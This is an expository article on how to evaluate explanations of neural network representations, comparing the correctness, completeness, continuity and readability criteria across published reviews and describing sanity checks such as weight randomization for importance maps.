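# How to evaluate explanations of learned representations: correctness, completeness, continuity and readability

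## What is being explained, and the four questions to ask of it

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of calculations. Training, rather than a programmer, determines these calculations by adjusting the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. For each input, the trained network computes many intermediate numbers, which are its learned representation of that input. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers exactly, but they have no labels saying what they mean. A growing number of methods try to explain in ordinary terms what the numbers represent or do.

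Such a method produces an explanation, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behavior in terms a human can understand. Judging an explanation takes four separate questions. Is it true of the model (correctness)? How much of what it is meant to explain does it cover (completeness)? Do similar things receive similar explanations (continuity)? Can a person easily understand it (readability)?

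### Layers, neurons, directions and features

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as $a^{(0)} = x$ and the output of layer $l$ as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one list per token at each layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and a single entry in it is called a neuron.

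Some neurons stand for nearly one thing. In the mid-2010s, researchers went through language networks neuron by neuron and found ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Many other neurons respond to several unrelated inputs. The likely reason, according to Liu and Deng (2026) in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, is that a language model represents more features than it has directions to put them in, so the features have to overlap.

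A direction is a fixed pattern across all the neurons of a layer at once. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a toy case with two neurons. Let the vector for "dogs" be [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" be [0.6, 1.8]; the activation for "dogs jump" is then their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The first neuron's 2.6 comes partly from the dogs and partly from the jumping, so that neuron alone reveals neither concept, while the two directions together account for the activation exactly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives the general form:

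$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that concept is present in the input. The idea that real activations have this additive form is called the linear representation hypothesis, and much current work depends on it.

Where nobody knows the directions in advance, a sparse autoencoder can propose some. This is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Liu and Deng describe two steps, encoding and decoding, which in a shorter notation are:

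$$z = \sigma(aE + b), \qquad \hat{a} = zD + c$$

In these equations, $a$ is the activation, $\hat{a}$ is its rebuilt copy, $E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder weights, $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. The encoder weights determine when a feature switches on, and the decoder weights determine what it then adds to the activation. What switches a feature on can differ in meaning from what the feature adds. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) studied dictionaries of about 16,000 to 128,000 features.

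Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are additive and rarely active. Joshi and colleagues stress that reconstructing activations well with one dictionary does not prove that no other dictionary would have worked.

Researchers use the word "feature" both for an internal unit and for what that unit represents, which causes confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the two as the vehicle and the content of a representation. It is safer to use "feature" only for the unit, whether a neuron or a direction, because an evaluation has to establish what the unit represents.

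### What the explanations look like

The simplest explanation is a label for one neuron or feature. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. One label was "days of the week". Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked it in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

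A set of concept directions explains a whole activation by splitting it into named parts. For [2.6, 1.5], the parts are "dogs" and "jump". In 2024, Templeton and colleagues identified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a real language model. When they strengthened it, the model kept writing about the bridge.

For image networks, the usual explanation is an input-importance map, which shows the regions of a picture that mattered. Most such maps explain a final prediction ("this is a bird"), but an embedding, the vector in which a network summarizes an image for later use, comes with no prediction to explain. In *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022) therefore treat every entry of the embedding as an output. They compute how strongly each entry reacts to small changes at each location, merge the resulting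 hundreds of maps into one, and stretch it to the size of the image. In one example, the maps from deeper layers highlight the eyes and nose. The merging method matters because a plain average can hide locations that affect the embedding. If four entries react to a spot with strengths −1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0, even though two of the entries depend on that spot. Averaging the absolute values or taking the variance avoids this.

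The newest kind of explanation is a free-text description of a single activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model, the verbalizer, to write these descriptions and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from them. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and "had to grab it", and took the activation at the line break. The verbalizer's text described a humorous verse about an animal, probably ending on "rabbit", and Claude did end its next line with "rabbit". The text also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges were not in the input.

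### State the claim before testing it

None of these explanations can be evaluated until someone has specified what it claims. For example, the label "this feature means dogs" can be read in at least three ways.

| Possible claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Words for dogs activate the feature and other words do not | Run the model on texts with and without dogs and record the feature's value | Whether the feature has any effect on the output |
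| The feature's value holds information about whether the text concerns dogs | Train a probe (a small classifier) to predict dogs from the value | Whether the model uses that information |
| The feature pushes the output toward dogs | Strengthen, remove or swap the feature's value and watch the output | Which inputs switch the feature on |

The claim that a feature holds information about something is the weakest of these. In the loosest sense of "represents" that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. A feature that fired on every word except those for dogs would hold perfect information about whether a word refers to dogs, but the explanation "fires on dogs" would describe the opposite of what it does.

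An activation can also carry information about a behavior without affecting it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A probe may accurately predict refusal from the activation at one layer, but some other concept encoded in an earlier layer may cause both that activation and the refusal. Changing the probed activation would then not affect whether the model refuses.

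A feature's effect on the output can differ from what activates it, even when the feature is well-behaved. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war when amplified. The two are consistent because the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, though the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A label based only on those inputs would miss the feature's effect on the output, which is easier to describe.

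Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same labels. They sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored highest under the original method. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test strings that fitted its label, and the label fitted only 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired. To test for effect, they used tasks that depend on the labelled concept. With the prompt "The year after Y is", for instance, one can replace a neuron's value with the value it took for a different year and check whether the answer changes to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested. The result shows that a label can score well on one reading and fail on another, though it covers only single neurons in an old model and does not rule out better results for sparse autoencoder features.

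Some philosophers would reserve the word "represents" for cases that meet several conditions at once. Harding's 2023 proposal, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase it, requires that a probe can recover the property from the activation, that removing this information harms the model's performance, and that patching the information in from another input makes the model mistake the present input for one with the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the account less general, and drops the condition about mistakes. An evaluator can leave that dispute unsettled, because each condition can be tested separately and its result reported on its own. Claims about directions need one more distinction. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a feature's values may be recoverable from the activations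 even when the data cannot determine which direction produced them.

### One feature, four ways to fail

Suppose a language model has a feature that fires equally strongly on every word for a dog or a cat ("puppy", "spaniel", "kitten") and on nothing else. If we are explaining only which inputs activate the feature, "fires on words for dogs and cats" does well on all four criteria. Small changes to this explanation make it worse in different ways.

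The explanation "Fires on words for dogs, cats and horses" fails on correctness if the feature does not fire on words for horses. It is still complete, because it covers everything that activates the feature, and it is easy to read. It could also meet the continuity criterion, since a method could give the same text to every near-copy of the feature.

"Fires on words for dogs" is incomplete because it leaves out half the cases. Leaving out cats also makes it incorrect if a label means, as Huang and colleagues take it to mean, that the neuron fires on all and only the inputs the label describes. Because of such overlaps, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a more recent review of evaluation measures, merges correctness and completeness into one criterion. Keeping them separate is still useful in practice because it shows whether to delete a false statement or add a missing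 one.

Continuity is a property of the method that produces explanations, so seeing it fail requires comparing at least two of them. Suppose a second feature responds almost identically to the first, and the method explains one as "fires on words for dogs and cats" and the other as "fires on words for the two most popular furry pets". Both explanations are true, complete and easy to read, but someone who saw them together would think the features were quite different, one about species and one about popularity. The difference disappears if the explanations are compared by the inputs they pick out. By that measure, fully correct and complete explanations of near-identical features are always close, so continuity can fail only if an explanation is wrong or incomplete. For example, if the method had explained one feature as "dogs" and the other as "cats", both explanations would be incomplete.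 A related property, consistency, is whether a second run of the method gives the same explanation of a single feature as the first run.

A printout of the feature's encoder weights, with the rule for turning them into a value, would fail only on readability. It is correct and complete, and it changes only slightly when the feature changes slightly, but nobody can take in several thousand numbers. Under Nauta and colleagues' definition it hardly counts as an explanation, so a description must be somewhat readable to qualify as one, and those that qualify can still be more or less readable.

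### Why looking reasonable is no test

Many evaluations have consisted of showing a few examples that look right. Nauta and colleagues found 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new explanation method, and one in three offered no evidence beyond such examples. An explanation that looks right is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people expect, but plausibility depends on the model as much as on the explanation.

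Suppose a network for recognizing dogs has learned, from poorly chosen photographs, to respond to grass. A correct importance map will highlight the grass instead of the dog. The map will look wrong, although it accurately describes a flawed model. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four possible cases using a picture that a model classifies as a bird. If the map looks sensible, either the model's logic is sound and the map is accurate, or the logic is flawed and the map fails to show it. If the map looks odd, either the logic is flawed and the map is accurate, or the logic is sound and the map is wrong. We cannot tell which case applies by looking at the map, and a wrong guess means distrusting a model that works or, more seriously, trusting one that does not.

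Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2018, as Nauta and colleagues recount, that maps meant to explain an image classifier can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and does not depend on the classifier. A viewer who sees the object's outline is inclined to accept it as the reason for the classifier's decision.

Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility among their criteria because people more readily accept and interpret explanations they expect. But a high plausibility score is not evidence of correctness, and an unexpected explanation may be the most valuable kind if it is true.

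### Three levels of evaluation

If a quick look by the developer is not enough, the explanation needs further testing. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which both reviews discuss. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with its intended users in their real work. For feature labels, these might be engineers tracing a fault in a deployed model. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as reading a label and choosing which of two sentences activates the feature. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy for quality, such as the length of the explanation or the change in the model's output when the program alters the parts of the input that a map marks as important.

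Computed proxies are the cheapest form of evaluation and the furthest from actual use. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them best suited to cases where user studies had already confirmed that people can interpret the kind of model in question. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments for leaving people out of the evaluation. User studies are hard to replicate, and they favor simple explanations close to what participants expected, which penalizes methods whose explanations are true but unexpected. Small changes in settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, too many for a panel to read.

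The appropriate level depends on the criterion. Correctness, completeness and continuity concern the relation between explanations and the network, so computed tests and interventions on the network can assess them directly, and a participant's approval adds little. Readability concerns people, so only readers can confirm it, though a short explanation in common words will probably be readable.

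## How the systematic reviews define and divide the criteria

Correctness, completeness, continuity and readability condense the dozens of qualities that researchers have asked for in an explanation. Researchers often give one quality several names or use one name for several qualities. In systematic reviews that try to organize these qualities, Nauta and colleagues arrive at twelve properties and Dembinsky and colleagues at seven. The two reviews largely agree about continuity but disagree about whether correctness and completeness are one criterion or two. Neither has a single entry for readability.

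### Twelve properties in three groups

Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles from twelve major computer-science conferences held between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. After removing workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects, they had 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. Of these, 312 introduced a new method.

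To sort the ways these papers judged explanations, they compiled twelve properties of a good explanation from earlier work. The set is called Co-12 because every property's name begins with "Co".

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanation is true of the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behavior it describes |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs receive identical explanations |
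| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs receive similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether it sets this outcome apart from others |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Whether it uses concepts people understand, combined in simple ways |
| Presentation | Compactness | How long it is |
| Presentation | Composition | How it is organized and in what format |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
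| User | Context | Whether it suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | Whether it agrees with what the user already knows or believes |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can correct it or interact with it |

Most other authors call coherence "plausibility". Nauta and colleagues define several of the properties in terms of a model's prediction on an input, but they also apply to learned representations if we replace the input with a feature or an activation. For example, contrastivity then means that different features receive different labels. A method that labeled half the features in a dictionary "common words" would do badly on contrastivity, even if all those labels were true.

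Nauta and colleagues also divide completeness in two. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's entire internal workings. A printout of every parameter and operation is fully reasoning-complete. Output-completeness is the extent to which the explanation accounts for the model's output. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree, trained to copy the network's predictions without regard to how the network makes them. It can have perfect output-completeness, but it has no reasoning-completeness.

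The carrot couplet shows the difference. Suppose an explanation of the activation at the line break stated only that the next line will end with "rabbit". It would account for the last word of the output, but not for how the model arrived at that word or for anything else the activation encodes.

Researchers have mostly tested output-completeness. Nauta and colleagues list four computed tests aimed mainly at it and none aimed mainly at reasoning-completeness, although a few correctness tests also measure the latter. Researchers usually only argue for reasoning-completeness when they choose a type of explanation, without testing it. This is a serious gap for work on learned representations, because researchers there usually want to know what the internal numbers contain, and the final output is only indirect evidence of that.

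### What researchers measured

Of the 312 papers, one in three offered only examples, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those user studies recruited domain experts, so about one paper in twenty tested its explanations on the kind of person who might use them.

The 58% figure also makes the field's evaluations look more thorough than they were, because 73 papers measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence. A paper could therefore count as quantitatively evaluated even if the evaluation only checked that explanations matched people's expectations, for example by comparing an importance map with a hand-drawn box around the object. Across all the papers, researchers measured coherence and output-completeness most often, ahead of correctness.

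These numbers describe papers from before researchers used language models to label neurons. The share of papers with quantitative evaluation was already rising slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%. An earlier survey by Nunes and Jannach, covering 1990 to 2017, found any evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21% of 190 studies.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined 108 papers from 2012 to 2024. About 32% relied on examples or user studies alone, and 43 papers evaluated their explanations quantitatively. The 32% is not directly comparable with Nauta and colleagues' 33%, which leaves out papers with user studies. But about 60% of the software engineering papers did not compare their method with any baseline, so weak evaluation continued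 after 2020, at least in this field.

### Seven desiderata

Dembinsky and colleagues first posted their review, known as VXAI, in June 2025 and published it in a journal in January 2026. They set out to collect the measures themselves, which are hard to search for because new ones tend to appear in papers about new explanation methods and have no shared vocabulary. So they began with existing surveys and followed the reference lists backwards. Of the 362 publications they included, 317 came from reference lists and 6 from the database search.

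Every publication included in the review proposed a measure or a variant of one, and the review combined the more than 400 measures into 41 groups. Its counts therefore cover the measures researchers have proposed, unlike Nauta and colleagues' percentages, which describe what researchers did in practice.

They then assigned each group to one or more of seven desiderata, meaning qualities one would want in an explanation:

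- Parsimony: the explanation is concise.
- Plausibility: it matches human expectations.
- Coverage: the method produces an explanation for everything it is meant to explain.
- Fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.
- Continuity: similar things receive similar explanations.
- Consistency: repeated runs give the same explanation.
- Efficiency: the method is quick and works on many models.

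Fidelity has by far the most groups of measures, with 18 aimed at it directly and 3 in part. Plausibility has 12, coverage and consistency have 2 each, and efficiency has 1. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score, however, and Dembinsky and colleagues ran no experiments to see which measures agree with one another.

Dembinsky and colleagues' preprint loosely ranks the desiderata. Fidelity comes first, because an explanation that need not be true could be anything. Consistency and continuity follow, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. The preprint warns against optimizing any one of these alone. For example, a method that reported the same concept for every input would be perfectly consistent, continuous and parsimonious, but almost certainly wrong.

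Two of their terms, "coverage" and "completeness", are easy to misread. Coverage can mean the share of features that have labels. A method that labels all 128,000 features in a large dictionary then has full coverage, even if its labels are incomplete because each mentions only a tenth of what activates its feature. Nauta and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of samples to which an explanation applies, which they treat as a measure of output-completeness. A reported coverage of 95% could therefore mean that 95% of features have labels or that an explanation applies to 95% of samples.

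The reviews disagree about what consistency requires. For methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, Nauta and colleagues include the requirement that two models with the same outputs on all inputs should receive the same explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can reach the same outputs by different internal reasoning. For learned representations they are surely right, because two networks trained from different random starting points may give the same outputs on every input and still encode the inputs differently. Correct explanations of their activations would have to differ too.

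### The terms side by side

Dembinsky and colleagues also compare their scheme with several older ones. Building on work by Markus and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues in 2021 divided explainability into interpretability (clarity, broadness and parsimony) and fidelity (completeness and soundness). In 2023, Hedström and colleagues described Quantus, a software library for scoring explanations, which sorts its measures into faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localization, randomization and axiomatic tests. The table below roughly matches the schemes to the four criteria, with the last two columns based on Dembinsky and colleagues' account.

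| Criterion | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Zhou and Markus | Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correctness | Fidelity | Soundness | Faithfulness, randomization |
| Completeness | Completeness (reasoning and output) | Fidelity | Completeness | No separate entry |
| Continuity | Continuity | Continuity | No entry | Robustness |
| Readability | Compactness, covariate complexity, composition, part of coherence | Parsimony, part of plausibility | Parsimony, clarity | Complexity |
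| Outside the four | Consistency, contrastivity, confidence, context, controllability | Consistency, coverage, efficiency | Broadness | Localization, axiomatic tests |

Randomization tests scramble the model's weights and check that the explanation changes. Localization tests compare an explanation with the region a person would pick, so they measure plausibility. Axiomatic tests check various formal properties, and Dembinsky and colleagues redistribute these tests among their own desiderata.

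The readability row is the most scattered. In Co-12 its parts fall into all three groups, with covariate complexity under content, compactness and composition under presentation, and coherence under the user. Each part covers a different way that a true explanation can be hard to understand. A label that lists 200 dog breeds uses familiar words but is not compact. "Fires when unit 4417 exceeds 0.3" is compact, but few readers know what unit 4417 is. A sentence with five nested clauses can be hard to follow because of its composition, even if its words are short and ordinary.

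Coherence affects readability because expected explanations are easier to take in, but a surprising explanation can also be easy to read. Evaluators should therefore measure readability by its other parts and report coherence separately.

Dembinsky and colleagues combine compactness and covariate complexity as parsimony and drop composition, because it describes a format and they see no way to measure it. They acknowledge that parsimony is only a proxy for whether people understand an explanation. The label about unit 4417, for example, would score very well on length whether or not readers understood it.

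Nauta and colleagues point out that compactness and completeness conflict. They cite Herman's proposal to first make the explanation correct and complete, without trying to simplify it, and then adapt it to its readers. This order helps evaluation because comparing the two versions will show whether shortening a true explanation has made it false.

The headings in these schemes are also a poor guide to what a given score measures. For example, the reviews differ on how to classify tests of whether two explanation methods give similar answers. Nauta and colleagues file them under coherence and insist that they do not measure correctness. Dembinsky and colleagues file them under plausibility, and partly under fidelity. Cao and colleagues list one such test, which compares the rankings produced by different explanation methods, as a measure of correctness. So a paper that reports high "correctness"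 may have shown only that two methods agree, and both could be wrong in the same way. It is safer to look up what the test did than to rely on its name.

### Later schemes, and how far they reach inside the model

Researchers had still not agreed on terms by mid-2025. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025), another systematic review, reports that the field lacks standard definitions of soundness, completeness, faithfulness and stability. It proposes a hierarchy of formal definitions and applies them to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes continuity, which is an ability of the system, from representativeness, which is the user's impression that one explanation holds for many similar cases.

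Most of this work concerns predictions. Of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced a method, 64% explained individual predictions, while 30% explained some general property of a model. The measures show a similar imbalance. Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 groups of measures for input-importance scores, such as the maps described earlier. They found published support for only 6 groups for explanations in terms of concepts, which usually come from a model's internal representations, and only 2 for explanations in natural language. They believe researchers could adapt many more, bringing the totals to 22 for concepts and 17 for natural language, but nobody had yet shown that the adapted versions work.

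*EXCODER* (2026) applies Co-12 tests to discrete latent representations of time series, which are sequences of codes that a model produces from a signal such as a sensor reading. Its tests of correctness include randomizing the model and deleting features. To test continuity, it varies the data slightly and checks whether the explanation stays the same. These tests can show which codes matter to a classifier, but claims about what a code stands for need separate evidence.

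*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) adapts the scheme to prototypes, typical examples used to explain a model's decisions. It keeps seven of the twelve properties and adds two criteria, one for the quality of the latent space (the space of learned representations) and one for how well the prototypes represent the data. The additions make sense because how informative a prototype is depends on the space in which the model compares it with other examples.

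Nauta and colleagues meant covariate complexity to capture whether people understand the concepts in an explanation. *From Confusion to Clarity* adapts the property by measuring it with a silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from other clusters. This changes the property's meaning from readability to the geometry of the representation, because points can form neat clusters that people can't interpret.

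*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) adapts Co-12 to text as 15 properties. One of them is whether an explanation acknowledges its own limitations or possible alternatives, which an importance map cannot do. The taxonomy covers explanations that a language model writes when prompted, which differ from a verbalizer's descriptions of single activations. Those descriptions are also newer than the reviewed literature, since Dembinsky and colleagues last searched databases in January 2025 and the first such descriptions discussed above date from 2026. Anyone who evaluates them has to adapt the criteria with little help from the reviews.

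### One criterion or two

Adapting the criteria requires deciding whether to treat correctness and completeness separately. Nauta and colleagues do, summarizing correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". In their example, an importance map that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct, but that pixel probably does not account for the model's output. If the map marks the whole image instead, it certainly includes everything that mattered, but it is probably wrong about how much most of the pixels mattered.

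Dembinsky and colleagues accept that an explanation can, in theory, be correct without being complete, or the reverse. But they argue that neither property is worth much alone, because a map misrepresents the model whether it leaves out a decisive region or adds an irrelevant one. They also find the two very hard to test separately. Since they want their desiderata to be independent of one another, they combine correctness and completeness into a single one, fidelity.

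The available tests give them some support. In one common procedure, a program deletes parts of the input one by one, starting with those the explanation ranks most important, and records how the model's output changes. Nauta and colleagues themselves list this procedure as a measure of correctness, output-completeness and compactness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also describes widely used tests of this kind as measuring a mix of the three.

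Whether merging is reasonable depends, I would argue, on what an explanation implies about the things it does not mention.

An importance map gives every pixel a value. If it gives zero to a pixel that mattered, it is wrong about that pixel, so incompleteness and incorrectness are the same fault. A free-text description, however, can be true and still cover very little. For example, "This activation concerns a carrot" can be true even if the activation also concerns a rhyme. Merging correctness and completeness therefore suits importance maps, for which researchers have developed most of the measures, much better than it suits text.

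An evaluator who treats omissions as errors can still count them separately from other errors. The test of GPT-2 XL neurons described earlier measured how often a neuron fired on strings that fitted its label, which bears on correctness, and how often the label fitted the strings on which the neuron fired, which bears on completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues' catalog also contains a test that they describe as reflecting completeness. For this test, Yeh and colleagues (2020) trained a second model to turn a concept explanation back into the network's activations, then measured how well the network could predict from the reconstructed activations.

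A small calculation shows what a merged score can hide. Imagine an activation that holds exactly ten facts. Explanation A makes five claims, all true. Explanation B makes twenty claims, of which ten are true and cover all ten facts, while the other ten are false. Let $P$ be the share of claims that are true and $R$ the share of facts that the explanation covers. A common way to combine two such shares is the harmonic mean:

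$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, while B has $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$. Both have $F \approx 0.67$, but a reader can trust everything in A and only half of B. An auditor looking for signs of a dangerous plan might prefer B, because A could have left the plan out and the auditor can check B's claims one at a time. Someone who must act on the explanation without checking it further should prefer A.

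The example also shows why correctness is often easier to test than completeness. An evaluator can estimate $P$ with only the claims and some way of checking them, but calculating $R$ requires a list of everything the activation holds, which nobody has for a real model.

Merging carries another risk because many authors use "fidelity" for agreement between an explanation's predictions and the model's. Nauta and colleagues stress that such agreement does not establish correctness. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, one can construct another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated importance maps. Dembinsky and colleagues recognize the problem and separate measures of whether a surrogate matches a model's outputs from measures of whether it matches the model's internal reasoning. But they count both toward fidelity, and 34 publications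 proposed measures of the first kind, compared with 3 for the second. A reader who sees "high fidelity" without further explanation should therefore assume that it refers to outputs.

Mutual information, which Nguyen and Martínez proposed as a measure in 2020, raises a similar difficulty. Write $E$ for the explanation and $Y$ for the model's output:

$$I(E;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid E)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output, and $H(Y \mid E)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues take high mutual information as a sign of both correctness and completeness, because it is symmetric. But it measures how much information the explanation carries about the output, which is closer to completeness, and it cannot detect a systematic falsehood. If a method always writes "dog" when the model has detected a cat, and "cat" when it has detected a dog, the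 explanation still determines the output exactly, so the mutual information is as high as it would be if every explanation were true.

Merging the two criteria into one score makes evaluation simpler and somewhat harder to game, because a method cannot earn a high combined score by naming one safe pixel or by marking the whole image. But a low combined score does not show which kind of error to fix. Separate scores show this and let users weigh the two errors according to their needs, but they take more work and can create a false impression of independent evidence. If both scores come from the same deletion test, for instance, one fault in the test can distort both. Deleting parts of an input often produces an input unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

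Scoring the criteria separately is worth the extra work for explanations of learned representations, especially those in free text. If the only available test measures two criteria together, the evaluator can report a combined result instead of entering it under both headings.

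## Testing correctness by changing the model or the input

Nobody has a full account of what a large network does, so an evaluator can rarely compare an explanation with the truth directly. Instead, the evaluator can change the model or the input and check whether the result fits the explanation. Of the four main ways to do this, it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work, which is to randomize the network's weights. The others are to try the explanation method on a model that people already understand, to train a network on data with a known structure, and to delete what the explanation names.

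Researchers developed most of these tests for importance maps of image classifiers. The tests also work for learned representations if we replace the class score with another number the network computes, such as the value of a feature or one entry of an embedding.

### Randomizing the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a method gives the same explanation after the weights are replaced with random numbers, the explanation does not depend on anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test. For the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a method that reports the gradient (how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input) gives the explanation $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes whenever the weights do. An edge detector's output would stay the same because it depends only on the input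 image.

They ran the test on image classifiers in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized the layer nearest the output, then also the one below it, and so on down to the input, comparing the map with the original at each step. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks can memorize their training images but cannot learn what a bird or a shoe looks like, so their maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

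Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was randomized. Its maps are sharp and attractive, probably because the method partly reconstructs the input image.

Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the input, so the outline of a bird remained visible even after several blocks of layers were random. The old and new maps still ranked the pixels similarly when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but the correlation fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on the similarity measure, so evaluators should report which one they used.

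Bertolini and colleagues adapted the check to embeddings, which have no class score. They compared the map $A(x)$ for a real image with the map for an image of pure noise, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1:

$$N = \text{mean}\,\lvert A(x) - A(x_{\text{noise}})\rvert$$

If a method reflects what the network has learned, this score should differ between a trained network and an untrained copy. With plain gradients, the score differed even in early layers. With activations multiplied by gradients, it differed only in deeper layers. With Grad-CAM, it differed only in very deep layers, which is consistent with Grad-CAM's pass in the earlier study because people normally apply it to the last convolutional layer. A pass therefore applies only to the layer tested.

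A similarity score also needs a baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, offers a good design. It randomizes all the weights at once with five different seeds, then compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps, the random models' maps with one another, and both kinds with the input. If maps from different random models closely resemble one another, the architecture and the input must be producing much of the map without any learning. If the maps closely resemble the input, the method may be mostly copying it. Nauta and colleagues also recommend several random runs, since two maps can be similar by chance.

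Passing this check shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. Both Nauta and colleagues and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of importance scores, describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. For example, if we reverse every sign in a correct map, the new map changes with the weights exactly as much as the original, so it also passes, but it marks the evidence for "bird" as evidence against.

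### False passes and false failures

Even as a minimum requirement, the check can give the wrong answer. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score. A common measure of similarity between maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains this factor:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

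Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that is merely noisy can therefore get the same result as one that is sensitive to the model. This favors gradient methods, because gradients in deep networks often look like noise.

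Correct explanations can also fail cascading randomization tests, which leave the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, so a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized a VGG-16 image classifier above its twelfth layer, faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent in the maps, while water and grass stayed unimportant.

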